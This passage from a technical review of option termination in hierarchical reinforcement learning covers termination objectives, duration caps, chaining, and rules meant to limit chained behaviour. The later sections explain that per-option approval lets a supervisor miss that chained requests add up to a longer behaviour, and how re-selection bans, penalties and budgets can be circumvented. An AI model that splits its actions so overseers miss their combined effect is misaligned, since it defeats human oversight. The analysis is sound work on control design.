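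Averaging the distribution of end states over all starts penalizes one-step options. An option that ends wherever it starts has an entropy of 6.7 bits if it starts equally often in all 104 cells of Four Rooms, even though its end state is perfectly predictable from any given start. An option that always runs to the east doorway has an entropy of zero. The penalty disappears if an option always starts in the same cell, because ending there immediately also gives an entropy of zero.

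### How β changes

Harutyunyan and colleagues derived how a change in β affects the option model. If β is a sigmoid with a separate parameter θ(x) for each state, then

∂P(f | s)/∂θ(x) = P(x | s) (1[x = f] − P(f | x)).

To make an option more likely to end in state f, the agent raises β in f and lowers it in the other states from which the option could reach f. The more likely the option is to reach f from a state, the more the agent lowers β there.

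The entropy depends only on these probabilities, so its gradient follows. The main term is the *reachability advantage*:

log P̄(x) − Σ P(f | x) log P̄(f).

β rises in x if the option ends there more often than in the states it would otherwise go on to, and falls if it ends there less often. No option values appear in this update.

Suppose an option starts equally often in states A, B and C. Every move leads to C with probability 0.6 and to A or B with probability 0.2 each, and β is 0.5 everywhere. The option then ends in C about 47% of the time and in A and B about 27% each, so ln P̄(C) is about −0.76. From C, it ends in C with probability 0.8 and in A or B with probability 0.1 each, so the average of ln P̄ over its final states is about −0.87. The advantage in C is the difference, +0.11, so β rises there. In A and B the advantage is −0.17, so β falls.

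The table compares the initial settings with three others that training might reach.

| β in A and B | β in C | Chance of ending in C | Entropy | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 1.53 bits | 1.0 step |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 87% | 0.68 bits | 1.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.7 | 100% | 0 bits | 1.8 steps |
| 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 0 bits | 166 steps |

When β is zero in A and B, the option always ends in C, whether it lasts an average of two steps or 166. The reachability advantage in C is therefore zero, and the gradient favors neither duration.

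An option that always ends in the same state has minimum entropy whichever state that is, so the objective doesn't determine which one the agent should learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected training to favour the most visited state and tested this with three states, one of which attracted the agent. Termination concentrated on that state alone, unless its termination probability β started too low. When they used P̄ itself as the objective, β rose close to 1 in two states.

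The full gradient also has a *trajectory advantage*, which corrects for states that are common endings overall but unlikely ones from the current start. If the probabilities are exact, this term averages to zero over all the starts, so it shouldn't change the direction of training. Yet when the term was removed in the three-state test, termination no longer concentrated on a single state, possibly because the algorithm uses estimated probabilities.

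### The algorithm

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs an option from its start s until it ends in f.
2. For each state x along the way, the agent adjusts β(x) according to how often the option ends in x compared with f, with the correction for the start.
3. It updates its estimate of P(f | x) by bootstrapping.
4. It moves its estimate of P̄(f) towards the average of these probabilities.
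5. It updates the option's policy and value from the task reward, as in option-critic.

In step 2, the comparison is zero when x is the state where the option ended, so β in that state would depend heavily on its initial value. To counter this, the algorithm subtracts the option's average update from the update in every state.

The derivation assumes that β does not affect where options start. In practice it does, because β changes option values, and these influence which option the agent picks. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the algorithm converged reliably anyway.

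### Results in Four Rooms

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the Termination Critic with option-critic in a Four Rooms task where the goal moved every 20 episodes. Option-critic tended towards a constant termination probability, β, of zero or one. The Termination Critic's options had high β in a few small regions and low β elsewhere, though some had more than one such region. Its average score was also higher than option-critic's throughout training.

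A separate experiment tested whether predictable endings help with planning. The researchers built sets of four options by hand, varying each option's destination and how tightly its terminations clustered around it. They added single actions to each set, ran ten rounds of value updates, and averaged the values over all rounds and goal locations. A higher average means accurate values spread faster.

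Sets of options with more predictable endings generally did better. Even options with random policies and random termination probabilities did better than single actions alone. The options learned by the Termination Critic did about as well as the better sets of hand-built options with random destinations. Those learned by option-critic with a deliberation cost gave only a small advantage over single actions.

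The experiment doesn't separate the effects of predictability and duration. If β is drawn at random between 0 and 1 in each state, options last only about two steps, while an option that ends only near its destination lasts until it gets there. Long options can spread values faster whether or not their endings are predictable. Comparing predictable and unpredictable options of the same average length would show how much predictability adds.

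The learning results are also in some doubt. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, left the Termination Critic out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results with their own implementation. Their implementation may have been at fault, but the method's evidence from learned options comes from one small maze.

### Making options end in different places

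Four options that all end at the east doorway have perfectly predictable endings, but having four of them is no more useful than having one. Kanagawa and Kaneko therefore trained β to maximise the *mutual information* between the option and its ending, given its start:

I = H(f | s) − H(f | s, o).

This is the uncertainty about the ending when only the start is known, minus the uncertainty that remains when the option is known as well. Suppose the agent picks equally often between two options in some cell:

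- If both always end at the east doorway, the mutual information is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.
- If each ends at the east or north doorway with equal probability, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
- If one always ends at the east doorway and the other always at the north doorway, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Their algorithm, InfoMax Option Critic, doesn't need to estimate the probability of every possible ending, which is difficult when there are many states. It trains a classifier to guess which option ran from the states where it started and ended. β(x) then changes in proportion to

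log p(o | s, x) − log p(o | s, f),

where p is the classifier's probability for the option that actually ran. If the classifier would give that option a probability of 0.9 for an ending in x but only 0.6 for the actual ending f, β rises in x.

This objective doesn't favour long options. In an open cell where moves never slip, four one-step options that each move in a different direction have a mutual information of two bits, the maximum for four options. The objective also doesn't stop β from settling at zero or one, so Kanagawa and Kaneko added a term that rewards uncertainty in β. This term is largest when β is 0.5, so it favours options that last two steps on average. In their continuous-control experiments, they also had to limit the size of each change to β.

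The researchers tested the algorithm in a Four Rooms maze with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant one worth 2. In ten trials, it found the best goal most of the time, while option-critic found it occasionally and an agent without options never did. One option-critic baseline included all of the researchers' other improvements, so comparing the algorithm with it isolates the effect of the termination objective better than a comparison with plain option-critic would.

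In a continuous version of the maze, InfoMax Option Critic found the best goal in four of five trials. In a billiards task where the goals moved every million steps, it adapted well, but so did the improved baseline without the new objective, so the benefit there must have come from the other changes. The algorithm did significantly worse with eight options than with two, four or six.

The learned options ended in clearly different regions. In one baseline, the agent reached the goal in the continuous maze with a single option that didn't terminate anywhere. These results support the claim that diverse endings can help exploration. However, the researchers chose the best model from several trials for these pictures, and they don't report how long the options lasted.

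### Detecting changes in the agent's experience

An option can also end when the agent's situation changes. In *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025) added a neural network to option-critic to detect such changes in windows of 20 steps. They had no correct labels to train it on, so they labelled moments as changes when the reward shifted abruptly or the value estimates suddenly turned out to be wrong. An extra training term then pushes the termination probability β up near the changes the network detects and down elsewhere.

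This method still depends on return. The labels come partly from rewards and value errors, and the ordinary termination gradient remains in the objective. That gradient can therefore keep pushing termination probabilities up, though the new term counteracts it wherever the network detects no change. An option's duration depends on how often the network detects changes, and a long stretch without them does not trigger termination.

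In Four Rooms, with more than 100 random seeds, the new agents took 36% fewer steps than option-critic with four options and 32% fewer with eight. In the 200 episodes after the goal moved, they took about 65% fewer steps. In Pinball, their reward peaked at about 9,500, compared with 8,500 for option-critic.

It is hard to attribute these gains to termination, because Arumugam and colleagues also pre-trained the intra-option policies on the detected segments and added a term that made the options behave differently. They didn't test these changes separately or report option durations. Their Four Rooms agents used the softmax temperature of 0.001 that can cause policy necrosis, so pre-training may have helped simply by giving the options better actions before they got stuck. The deliberation-cost baseline in Pinball is also weak, since its cost was 0.1 while the goal is worth 10,000.

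### Inferring terminations from recorded behaviour

*Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) and *Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference* (2020) treat terminations as hidden events in existing recordings of an agent or a person at work. Both train options, termination functions and a policy over options to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

*Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) computes this likelihood one step at a time. An option may be running because it was already running and did not end, or because some option ended and the policy over options picked it. Suppose East was certainly running, β is 0.1, and the policy picks East or North with equal probability after a termination. The chance that North is now running is 5%.

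The next recorded move is north, which the option North takes with probability 0.9 and East with probability 0.05. The chance that North is running rises to 49% after this move and to 94% after a second move north. Training would therefore raise East's β around the point where the moves changed, without using the reward.

Likelihood alone does not determine how long an option should last. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, point out that one-step options can reproduce a recording perfectly, and so can a separate option for each whole trajectory. They therefore add a penalty equal to the average number of options per trajectory multiplied by the entropy of the choice among options. This is roughly the number of bits needed to record which options ran.

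Imagine recordings that each combine three ten-step stretches, chosen independently and equally often from four kinds.

| Type of option | Options per recording | Bits per choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, with four directions used equally often | 30 | 2 | 60 bits |
| One for each kind of ten-step stretch | 3 | 2 | 6 bits |
| One for each of the 64 possible recordings | 1 | 6 | 6 bits |

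The penalty strongly disfavours one-step options, but it doesn't distinguish the ten-step options from those that last the whole recording. Storing 64 options would take more space than storing four, but Jiang and colleagues don't directly penalise model size. In their method, the designer fixes the number of options in advance, which can rule out a separate option for every recording.

Training tended to get stuck on one-step options even though they scored badly, so the researchers forced every option to last at least three steps during training and removed this minimum afterwards. They report that agents using the resulting options solved new tasks with less experience than agents using options trained on likelihood alone.

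Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for boundaries inside a neural network already trained to predict expert agents' actions (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*). They trained a second network to steer the first one's internal activations, with a switching unit that determined when to change the steering. During this training, the second network was given the whole recording, including what came later, but no rewards or subgoal labels.

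It learned to keep the same steering for many steps and to change it when the expert moved to a new subgoal. Reinforcement learning that chose between these learned behaviours then solved maze and simulated-robot tasks with rare rewards, where ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained network failed.

This is good evidence that useful boundaries can be learned without training β on return, but it comes from tasks that the researchers built out of subgoals and from recordings of agents already pursuing those subgoals. An agent that starts without such recordings has to find useful behaviour first. Methods that infer options can also still depend on return. *SOAP-RL* (2024), for example, treats options as hidden variables but weights the probabilities by return.

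### What separating termination from return changes

The argument that options drift towards a single step assumes that β follows the option advantage. In the Termination Critic it doesn't, so noise that makes another option look better no longer raises β directly. Value estimates still affect β indirectly, because they influence where the agent starts each option and where the option's policy takes it.

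Liu and Jing nevertheless call the Termination Critic a stopgap, as they do deliberation costs. Later in the paper, they say their argument applies only to termination rules trained on return, and they leave open whether predictability-based termination or a deliberation cost can be shown to help.

If training ignores return, an agent following an option that ends at a doorway may also walk past a goal in the middle of the room, because nothing in training raises β there. A β trained only on predictability therefore lacks the guarantee of the interruption theorem.

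The new objectives also determine duration only indirectly. If an option ends at a doorway and the rooms become twice as wide, the option will last about twice as long, although its ending is just as predictable.

The Termination Critic does not ensure that an option ends. Its objective assumes that from every state, the option can reach some state where β is above zero. A sigmoid satisfies this in principle, but β can be so small that the episode ends first. The estimated ending probabilities may then add up to much less than one, which makes the entropy misleading. Suppose an option has a 1% chance of ending before the episode does, spread equally over four cells. If it does end, the uncertainty about where is two bits, but the formula gives only 0.09, and it would give zero, the best possible score, to an option that never ends.

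Harutyunyan and colleagues recognised this problem. Their algorithm didn't collapse this way in their experiments, but they say that how to ensure options end in general is an open problem. Even a solution would guarantee only that each option ends eventually, not within any particular number of steps.

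## Does a cap on option duration limit how far ahead the agent acts?

The simplest way to guarantee that options end is to stop each one after a set number of steps. This cap limits how long the agent can go without choosing an option, but a behaviour can last longer than the cap because the agent can choose the same option again. The agent can also still pursue rewards that lie far beyond the end of the current option.

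### How a duration cap works

Suppose the cap is T steps. A counter n starts at zero when an option starts and rises by one with every step. When the agent arrives in state s after n steps, the option ends with probability

β(s) if n < T, and 1 if n = T.

A termination at n = T is a *forced end*. If β is the same in every state, the expected duration is (1 − (1 − β)^T)/β.

| β | Expected duration without a cap | Expected duration with a cap of 10 |
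|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2.0 steps |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 6.5 steps |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 9.6 steps |
| 0 | until the episode ends | 10 steps |

The cap hardly affects options that are already short, so it does nothing about the drift towards one step. It mainly affects whole-episode options.

Training can't remove a cap of T steps. When the cap forces an option to end, it ends whatever the parameters θ are, so the derivative of the termination probability with respect to θ is zero, and so is the termination gradient. Even if training pushes the learned termination probability β to zero in every state, the option still ends after T steps.

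The counter can also sit outside the agent's neural network. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), a layer of software between the agent and its environment tracks which option is running, counts its steps and returns control to the policy over options when the chosen number of steps is up. The policy over options picks that number from a fixed list when it picks the option, so the system has no learned β, and the longest entry on the list acts as a cap.

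A counter complicates learning. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues had to extend their definition of an option to allow a "timeout", because an ordinary termination function depends only on the current state. They used the term *semi-Markov* for options that depend on what has happened since they started. An agent generally has to run a semi-Markov option to the end before it can learn from it, whereas it can learn about an ordinary option from any fragment of a run. One way around this is to treat the counter as part of the state. In Four Rooms with a cap of 10, this turns 104 cells into 1,040 combinations of cell and count.

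### How a capped agent can follow the uncapped path

*Chaining* means running options one after another so that together they carry out a behaviour longer than any one of them may last. The simplest chain repeats a single option. Compare an agent that runs an option for 40 steps with one that has the same option and a cap of 10:

1. For the first ten steps, the two agents pick actions with the same probabilities.
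2. At the forced end, the capped agent's policy over options picks the same option again.
3. The option's policy and β depend only on the current state, so the option carries on as if it had never stopped.
4. The same thing happens at steps 20 and 30.

Every path is equally likely for both agents. The capped agent has three more terminations, but all three are re-selections.

The argument requires that the option can start in the state where the cap ends it, which is usually true. Sutton and colleagues consider it natural to assume that an option can start in any state where it might continue, and their hallway options meet this condition. In option-critic, every option can start in any state.

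The option's policy also must not depend on how long the option has been running. An option that plays a fixed sequence of 20 moves would start over after ten, so the agent could reach the eleventh move only by choosing another option that begins there. An option with memory could continue from where it stopped if the memory survives the forced end.

The policy over options also needs enough information to continue the right option after a cap ends it. Sutton and colleagues mention a pair of options, for picking up an object and putting it down, that may require different actions in the same state. If the cap ends one of them while a robot's arm is halfway to the table, the arm's position alone isn't enough to tell which one was running. A policy that chooses only by position would sometimes continue the wrong one, so it also needs to observe the previous option or something else that distinguishes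 the two tasks.

Even with all this information, an agent that is still exploring won't always re-select the option that the cap ended. If it has two options and picks one at random 10% of the time, it switches at 5% of the forced ends where it would have continued if it weren't exploring.

### Why extra choices can't lower the best return

The 1999 interruption theorem gives conditions under which extra chances to choose do no harm. If an agent's values are exact and its policy over options is fixed, it never does worse by ending an option o in a state s where Q(s, o) < V(s).

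To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only the first option it runs and must follow the old rules after that. It earns what it did before unless it interrupts, in which case it gets V(s) instead of the lower Q(s, o), so its value at the start can't fall. The same reasoning applies to each later option, so the value can't fall if the agent may interrupt all of them.

In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues intended results of this kind for engineers, who often have a set of ready-made robot controllers, each good at one subtask, and need a way to switch among them. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends interruption to agents that maximise their average reward per step, so interruption doesn't depend on discounting.

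Unlike interruption, a cap ends an option even where continuing is worth more than choosing again, and the theorem doesn't cover this case. With a fixed policy over options, a cap can hurt performance. For example, if the policy picks East or North at random, ending the option halfway across the room sends the agent towards the wrong doorway half the time.

The capped agent avoids this harm if its policy over options can adapt. At a forced end, the current option is one of the choices, so

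max Q(s, o′) ≥ Q(s, o),

where the maximum runs over all available options. An agent that remembered its current option could copy the best uncapped agent exactly, by re-selecting at every forced end. In an MDP, the state already contains everything that matters for future reward, so the best policy that looks only at the state does at least as well as one that also uses memory. The best achievable return under a cap is therefore at least as high as without one, as long as each choice is free and the conditions for re-selection hold.

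It can even be higher. In the landmark task, for example, forced ends would give the agent chances to turn before reaching a landmark.

### A 40-step corridor

An agent in a corridor receives a reward of 1 on its fortieth step forward and nothing before that. With γ = 0.99, the starting state is worth 0.99³⁹, or about 0.676, if the agent can walk the whole way with a single option.

With a cap of 10 steps, the agent needs four runs of the same option, and it can work out the values backwards from the goal. The discount over each ten-step run is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

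| Steps already taken | Value of going forward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99⁹ × 1 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.904 × 0.914 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 0.904 × 0.826 | 0.747 |
| 0 | 0.904 × 0.747 | 0.676 |

A duration cap doesn't remove the value of the next state from the calculation, so the start is worth the same as before. The agent receives no reward during the first run, but the run ends in a state worth 0.747, and bootstrapping passes that value back to the start. If the agent counted only the rewards it collected before each forced end, the start would be worth nothing, and the agent would have no reason to go forward until it was within ten steps of the goal.

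How far ahead the agent looks depends much more on the discount factor than on the cap. If a reward of 1 arrived at every step forever, an agent with γ = 0.99 would get about 90% of its total value from rewards after the tenth step, whether its options lasted one step or a hundred.

The cap can still make the corridor harder to learn. Suppose all values start at zero and the agent updates an option's value only when the option ends.

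- Without a cap, the first successful walk raises the value of the start.
- With a cap of 10, the first success raises only the value at step 30. The value then moves back by one run per success, so it takes four successes to reach the start.

The cap may also delay the first success. Suppose an untrained agent chooses between Forward and Back with equal probability. Without a cap, one choice of Forward covers the whole walk, so the agent chooses correctly half the time. With the cap, it has to choose Forward four times in a row to get there without turning back, which has a probability of 1/16.

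*Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* describes a conflict between efficient learning, which favours long options, and the quality of the solution, which can favour short ones when the available options don't suit the task. With the paper's method, an agent could obey a cap on duration and still learn the values its options would have without the cap.

### Evidence from one-step options and re-selection

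A search found no experiment comparing option-critic trained with and without a duration cap, though one may exist. Henaff and colleagues varied how many lengths their policy over options could choose from, which also changed the maximum option length. This is close to a direct test, but their system has no learned termination function for a cap to override.

Forcing every option to last one step is equivalent to a duration cap of one step. This made no clear difference to Liu and Jing's frozen agents when every step carried a penalty. But the learned options were probably short already, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer options. With the original reward, the effect of learned termination changed direction as the number of options grew.

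In the same experiments, Liu and Jing's agents with a single one-step option, trained with random exploration, took 36.5 steps on average to reach the goal and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Each agent re-selected its only option after every step, so the average walk was a chain 36.5 times as long as the cap. Any agent that picks single actions has a cap of one step, and such agents regularly learn tasks that take hundreds of steps.

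Agents with several options also chain them. In the Four Rooms tests by Ammoura and colleagues, plain option-critic terminated options 17.1 times per episode but switched only 7.4 times, so it re-selected the same option after about 57% of terminations. Choosing randomly among the four options would have re-selected the same one 25% of the time.

The table shows how long the agent stays with one option on average, counting a re-selection of the same option as a continuation. These lengths come from each method's average number of steps and switches.

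| Method | Terminations followed by re-selection | Option duration | Stretch with the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain option-critic | 57% | 1.5 steps | 3.2 steps |
| Constant cost, η = 0.005 | 44% | 1.7 steps | 2.9 steps |
| Constant cost, η = 0.01 | 55% | 2.3 steps | 4.9 steps |
| Duration-dependent cost | 34% | 27.3 steps | 34.0 steps |
| Opportunity cost | 26% | 3.0 steps | 3.2 steps |

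A two-step cap would interrupt many of the opportunity-cost agent's options but few of plain option-critic's, even though both agents stay with the same option for 3.2 steps on average.

These options ended because β was above zero, not because of a cap, and training raises β most where another option looks better. A cap also ends options that the agent would prefer to continue, so the agent might re-select the same option even more often after a forced end.

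### A controller that picks option lengths from a list

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* describes a working system in which no option can last longer than 128 steps. The system builds on the method of Henaff and colleagues. The designer supplies several reward functions, such as rewards for exploring new areas or eating food. The policy over options, called the controller, chooses a weight for each reward function and whether to follow the resulting option for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps.

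The 128-step limit on each option doesn't prevent long play, because the agent can chain options together. A stretch of 1,000 steps, for example, takes as few as ten options: seven of 128 steps and one each of 64, 32 and 8. The agent plays NetHack, where the player descends through a large dungeon to recover an amulet. Human players take between 10,000 and 100,000 turns to win. At one turn per step, an agent would have to chain at least 79 options to play for 10,000 turns, and at least 782 for 100,000. These turn counts come from successful human games rather than the agent's own episodes, and no artificial agent has ever won.

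Henaff and colleagues use much the same reasoning to explain why their options didn't shrink to the shortest length. Running an option once for k steps earns the controller the same reward as running it twice for k/2 steps, apart from discounting. Their training also rewards the controller for varying its choices, so with enough experience it should spread them over the equivalent lengths instead of settling on the shortest.

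Options in both systems also learn to pursue rewards that would come after they end. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, each option learns to maximise its own reward as if it would keep control for the rest of the episode. An option that the controller runs for only two steps therefore still picks actions for rewards that would come hundreds of steps later. Henaff and colleagues do this by bootstrapping. They add up an option's rewards until the controller switches to another option, then add the first option's own estimate of the reward it would have received if it had continued.

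The controller's effective horizon doesn't depend on the 128-step limit either, because rewards are discounted per step, not per option. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value, however many options lie in between. When the researchers varied the controller's discount factor, performance changed little. They concluded that the hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, not by helping the agent reason over long periods.

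A cap might still matter for learning in tasks where an agent has to persist without reward. In one of Henaff and colleagues' tests, the agent fights a horde of zombies and must regularly retreat to a temple to heal, which can take more than 100 steps and earns no reward. Agents that chose single actions stopped improving after about five kills, while the agent with options kept improving. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, the agent with options succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did.

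Those results don't isolate the effect of option length. The successful agent also had a separate reward for each option, such as one for regaining health. A version with options but without those rewards did no better than agents without options. Agents that chose single actions solved all the standard versions of the maze with enough training.

### What a cap does limit

With a cap of T, the policy over options chooses at least once every T steps, which limits how long a single bad choice can last. If an agent explores by trying a poor option, or its preferred option is stuck on a wrong action, it can choose again after at most T steps.

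A cap also gives neglected options more chances to run. Suppose an agent with two options picks the weaker one 5% of the time, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If options run for the whole episode, the weaker option gets a turn in one episode out of 20. With a cap of 10 steps and β at zero, the agent makes 100 choices per episode and picks the weaker option about five times. The weaker option still controls only 5% of the steps on average, but it gets experience in almost every episode and from many starting points.

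Forcing an option to end also limits how long the agent must wait before it can react to a change. If a doorway closes just after an option starts and the option can't detect it, a cap of 10 lets the policy over options respond within ten steps. If the closure is equally likely at any point during the option's run, the average delay is about five steps. But if the policy's value estimates don't yet reflect the closure, it may select the same option many times before they are corrected.

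The same limit applies to outside supervision. If a person or a monitoring program has to approve every option before it starts, a cap guarantees a check at least once every T steps, and a refusal can stop the agent. This is an advantage over an option that may run until the episode ends. In the corridor example, however, the supervisor would see four separate requests to go forward for ten steps. A supervisor who considers each request on its own can't tell that they add up to a walk of 40 steps or where that walk leads.

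Steps don't all take the same amount of time, either. The NetHack agent learned to enter the keys 9, 9, then 8, which makes its character wait and heal for 99 turns. It can enter this command three times in nine steps, so even a cap of 10 steps could let almost 300 turns pass between choices. To limit the time between choices, the cap has to count time in the environment instead of the agent's actions.

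### Charging for forced ends

If the agent also has a deliberation cost η, the designer has to decide whether a forced end counts as a termination. The papers on deliberation costs discussed earlier don't settle this, but their equations show the consequences of either choice.

Suppose forced terminations do incur the penalty, and the agent discounts it like any other reward. In the corridor, the option ends only when the cap forces it to, and reaching the goal adds no penalty.

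| Cap | Forced ends before the goal | Value of the start with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.651 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 39 | 0.355 |

Each extra choice now carries a penalty, so a cap can lower the best achievable return. The penalty still doesn't discourage re-selection in particular, because it is the same whether the agent continues with the same option or switches. With a cap of 10, the start state's value stays positive until η reaches about 0.27, so below that threshold walking to the goal is better than an alternative that earns nothing.

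The cost also protects the current option less and less as the forced end approaches. Assume a long episode in which every option runs to the cap. If the agent ends its option now, it pays η immediately and again every T steps. If it continues for the remaining m steps, it postpones all these payments by m steps. The benefit of waiting is

η (1 − γ^m) / (1 − γ^T).

With T = 10, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, this is about 0.0090 with nine steps left, 0.0051 with five and 0.0010 with one. Another option has to be clearly better to justify a switch early in a run, but only slightly better just before the forced end. The agent can learn this pattern only if its termination function and value estimates have access to the counter.

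Exempting forced ends from the switching cost has the opposite effect, because the agent can avoid the cost by waiting for the cap. Suppose the current option loses 0.002 per step compared with a better one, and switching now has a cost of 0.01. With four steps left before the cap, waiting loses about 0.008, so the agent waits. With six steps left, waiting would lose about 0.012, so it switches immediately.

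With the simpler form of deliberation cost, which affects only the termination gradient (λ = 0), charging for forced ends doesn't change what the agent learns, because the gradient at a forced end is zero.

### Why chaining needs no intent to evade

An agent can keep re-selecting the same option without knowing about the cap or trying to get around it. After ten steps in the corridor, the agent compares its options and picks the one with the highest value, which is to go forward. It would make the same choice if it had just started the episode in that cell, so it doesn't need to remember what it was doing before.

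Sutton and colleagues designed options so that an agent could chain them just as it chains single actions. They define the *composition* of two options as running the first to its end and then the second, and they treat the result as another option. Four ten-step runs in the corridor therefore make up a single 40-step option, even though no run exceeds the cap. In a hierarchy with more levels, an option can also choose among other options, so a cap on only the lowest level still lets higher-level options run for the whole episode.

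An agent re-selects an option after a forced end whenever maximising return takes longer than the cap, so re-selection alone doesn't show that training has gone wrong. Training the agent to choose options more accurately will make it chain them more reliably.

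## Which rules could stop an agent from chaining options past a duration limit?

A duration cap leaves the agent free to choose its next option, so limiting longer behaviour requires another rule. A designer could forbid re-selecting an option, penalize every termination, limit the total number of steps, train each option only on the reward within its own span, or ask an overseer to judge each option. Only the limit on total steps bounds how long the agent acts regardless of what it has learned, by setting a deadline for the whole task.

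Researchers have tested short-horizon training and outside approval on other systems. The evidence on bans, penalties and step budgets comes only from the definitions of options and from worked examples. The examples below use the 40-step corridor with γ = 0.99 and a cap of 10 steps, where the start state has a value of 0.676 for an agent that can chain options freely.

### Banning re-selection

One rule bans the agent from choosing the option that just ended as its next option. The ban must apply after every termination. If it applied only when the limit forced an option to end, the agent could end the option just before the limit and choose it again.

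The ban stops an agent from crossing the corridor by repeating Forward, but two options that have both learned to go forward can alternate every ten steps. With only one forward option, an agent that can also pick single actions can run Forward for ten steps, take one step forward as a single action, and run Forward again, still reaching the goal in 40 steps. If its only alternative to Forward is an option that steps back once and then ends, the walk takes 48 steps and the start state's value is 0.624.

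The ban blocks the walk if every other option leads away from the goal for a full ten steps. But training on return tends to teach any option that has to run in the middle of the corridor to go forward there, because doing so increases the return. The ban therefore encourages duplicate options, which the agent can use to get around it. A stricter ban could compare the options' action probabilities instead of their names, but the agent could still get around it by inserting a single filler step.

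The ban on re-selecting an option right after it ends also blocks harmless repetition. In Ammoura and colleagues' tests, plain option-critic re-selected the same option after 57% of terminations, and under the ban it would have to choose a different one each time. An agent with only one option couldn't continue.

### Charging for every termination

A deliberation cost η penalizes chaining if it also applies when the duration limit forces an option to end. The agent incurs η at a forced end regardless of what it does next, so that penalty can't influence its choice. Only later penalties can, and in the corridor fewer of them remain as the agent nears the goal.

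| Steps already taken | Charges still to come | η above which going on doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0 | none |

A penalty of 0.35 would keep the agent from starting toward the goal, but if it were already ten steps along, it would continue.

These thresholds assume that the agent can give up without a penalty, for example by ending the episode. If it has to keep acting, it also receives a penalty every ten steps for standing still. Over a long episode these penalties add up to about 9.5η, compared with 2.5η for the walk to the goal. The penalty then makes the goal more attractive, because reaching it prevents further penalties.

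Like any deliberation cost, the charge also encourages longer options, though here only up to the cap. Its size has to suit the scale of the rewards.

### Limiting the total number of steps

A step budget uses a counter that doesn't restart when an option ends. After B steps the agent has to stop, whichever options it has run. Alternating options or inserting filler steps doesn't extend the budget, because every action counts toward it.

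With a budget of 40, the agent can still chain four runs and reach the goal. With a budget of 39, it can't reach the goal at all. The best choice in a state now depends on the number of steps left, b:

V_b(s) = max E[ r + γ V_(b−1)(s′) ], with V_0 = 0.

At the start of the corridor, an agent with 45 steps left should head for the goal, while one with 30 left should take any smaller reward within reach, so the agent needs to observe how many steps remain.

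The drawback is that the agent can't do any task that takes longer than the budget. But a generous budget hardly limits chaining. One long enough for a winning game of NetHack would leave room for dozens of 128-step options.

Renewing a small budget can undo the limit. If someone grants the agent a second budget of 20 steps and leaves it where it stopped, it can cross the whole corridor. Whether it heads for the goal during the first 20 steps depends on training. It has a reason to only if its value estimates include rewards from the next budget, and in that case the budget acts as a longer duration cap.

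### Training each option only on its own reward

When an option ends, ordinary training moves the value of its last step towards the target r + γV(s′). Cutting the bootstrapping at the boundary reduces that target to r. In the corridor, the agent then has no reason to go forward until it is within ten steps of the goal.

The cut has to apply to both the options and the policy over options. Suppose a small reward for exploring teaches the options to move forward. If the policy over options still learns from V(s′), it can learn to chain four option runs to reach the goal.

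The value estimates also have to depend on the step counter. Without it, the estimate for a cell mixes runs that are about to end there with runs that have just started, and the agent bootstraps from that mixed estimate within a run. If one arrival in ten is a forced end, each step multiplies the value by 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 on average, and the start is worth 0.891³⁹, or about 0.011. Because this is still above zero, an agent that picks the highest value walks towards the goal, and the cut acts only as heavier discounting. Adding the counter to the state prevents this, as does training on the rewards actually collected in each run without bootstrapping.

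A learned termination function causes a different problem. Under this rule, ending an option has a value of zero, so the option advantage is the reward still to come within the span. Training therefore lowers the termination probability β when rewards are positive and raises it when every step carries a penalty, since ending the option avoids further penalties. Once options last one step, the agent is optimized only for its next reward.

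### When short-horizon training still pays off later

Even a correct cut doesn't guarantee that the agent ignores later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that change their own future inputs. In one test, an agent repeatedly played a game against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
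|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but reduces the next reward by 1. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should always defect, even though always cooperating earns more over time, averaging 0 per step instead of −0.5.

Agents that learned by plain policy gradients almost always defected. Adding *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, often led agents in large populations to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

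In another version, an agent learned action values by Q-learning, without selection between agents. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This can make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would earn more at any step.

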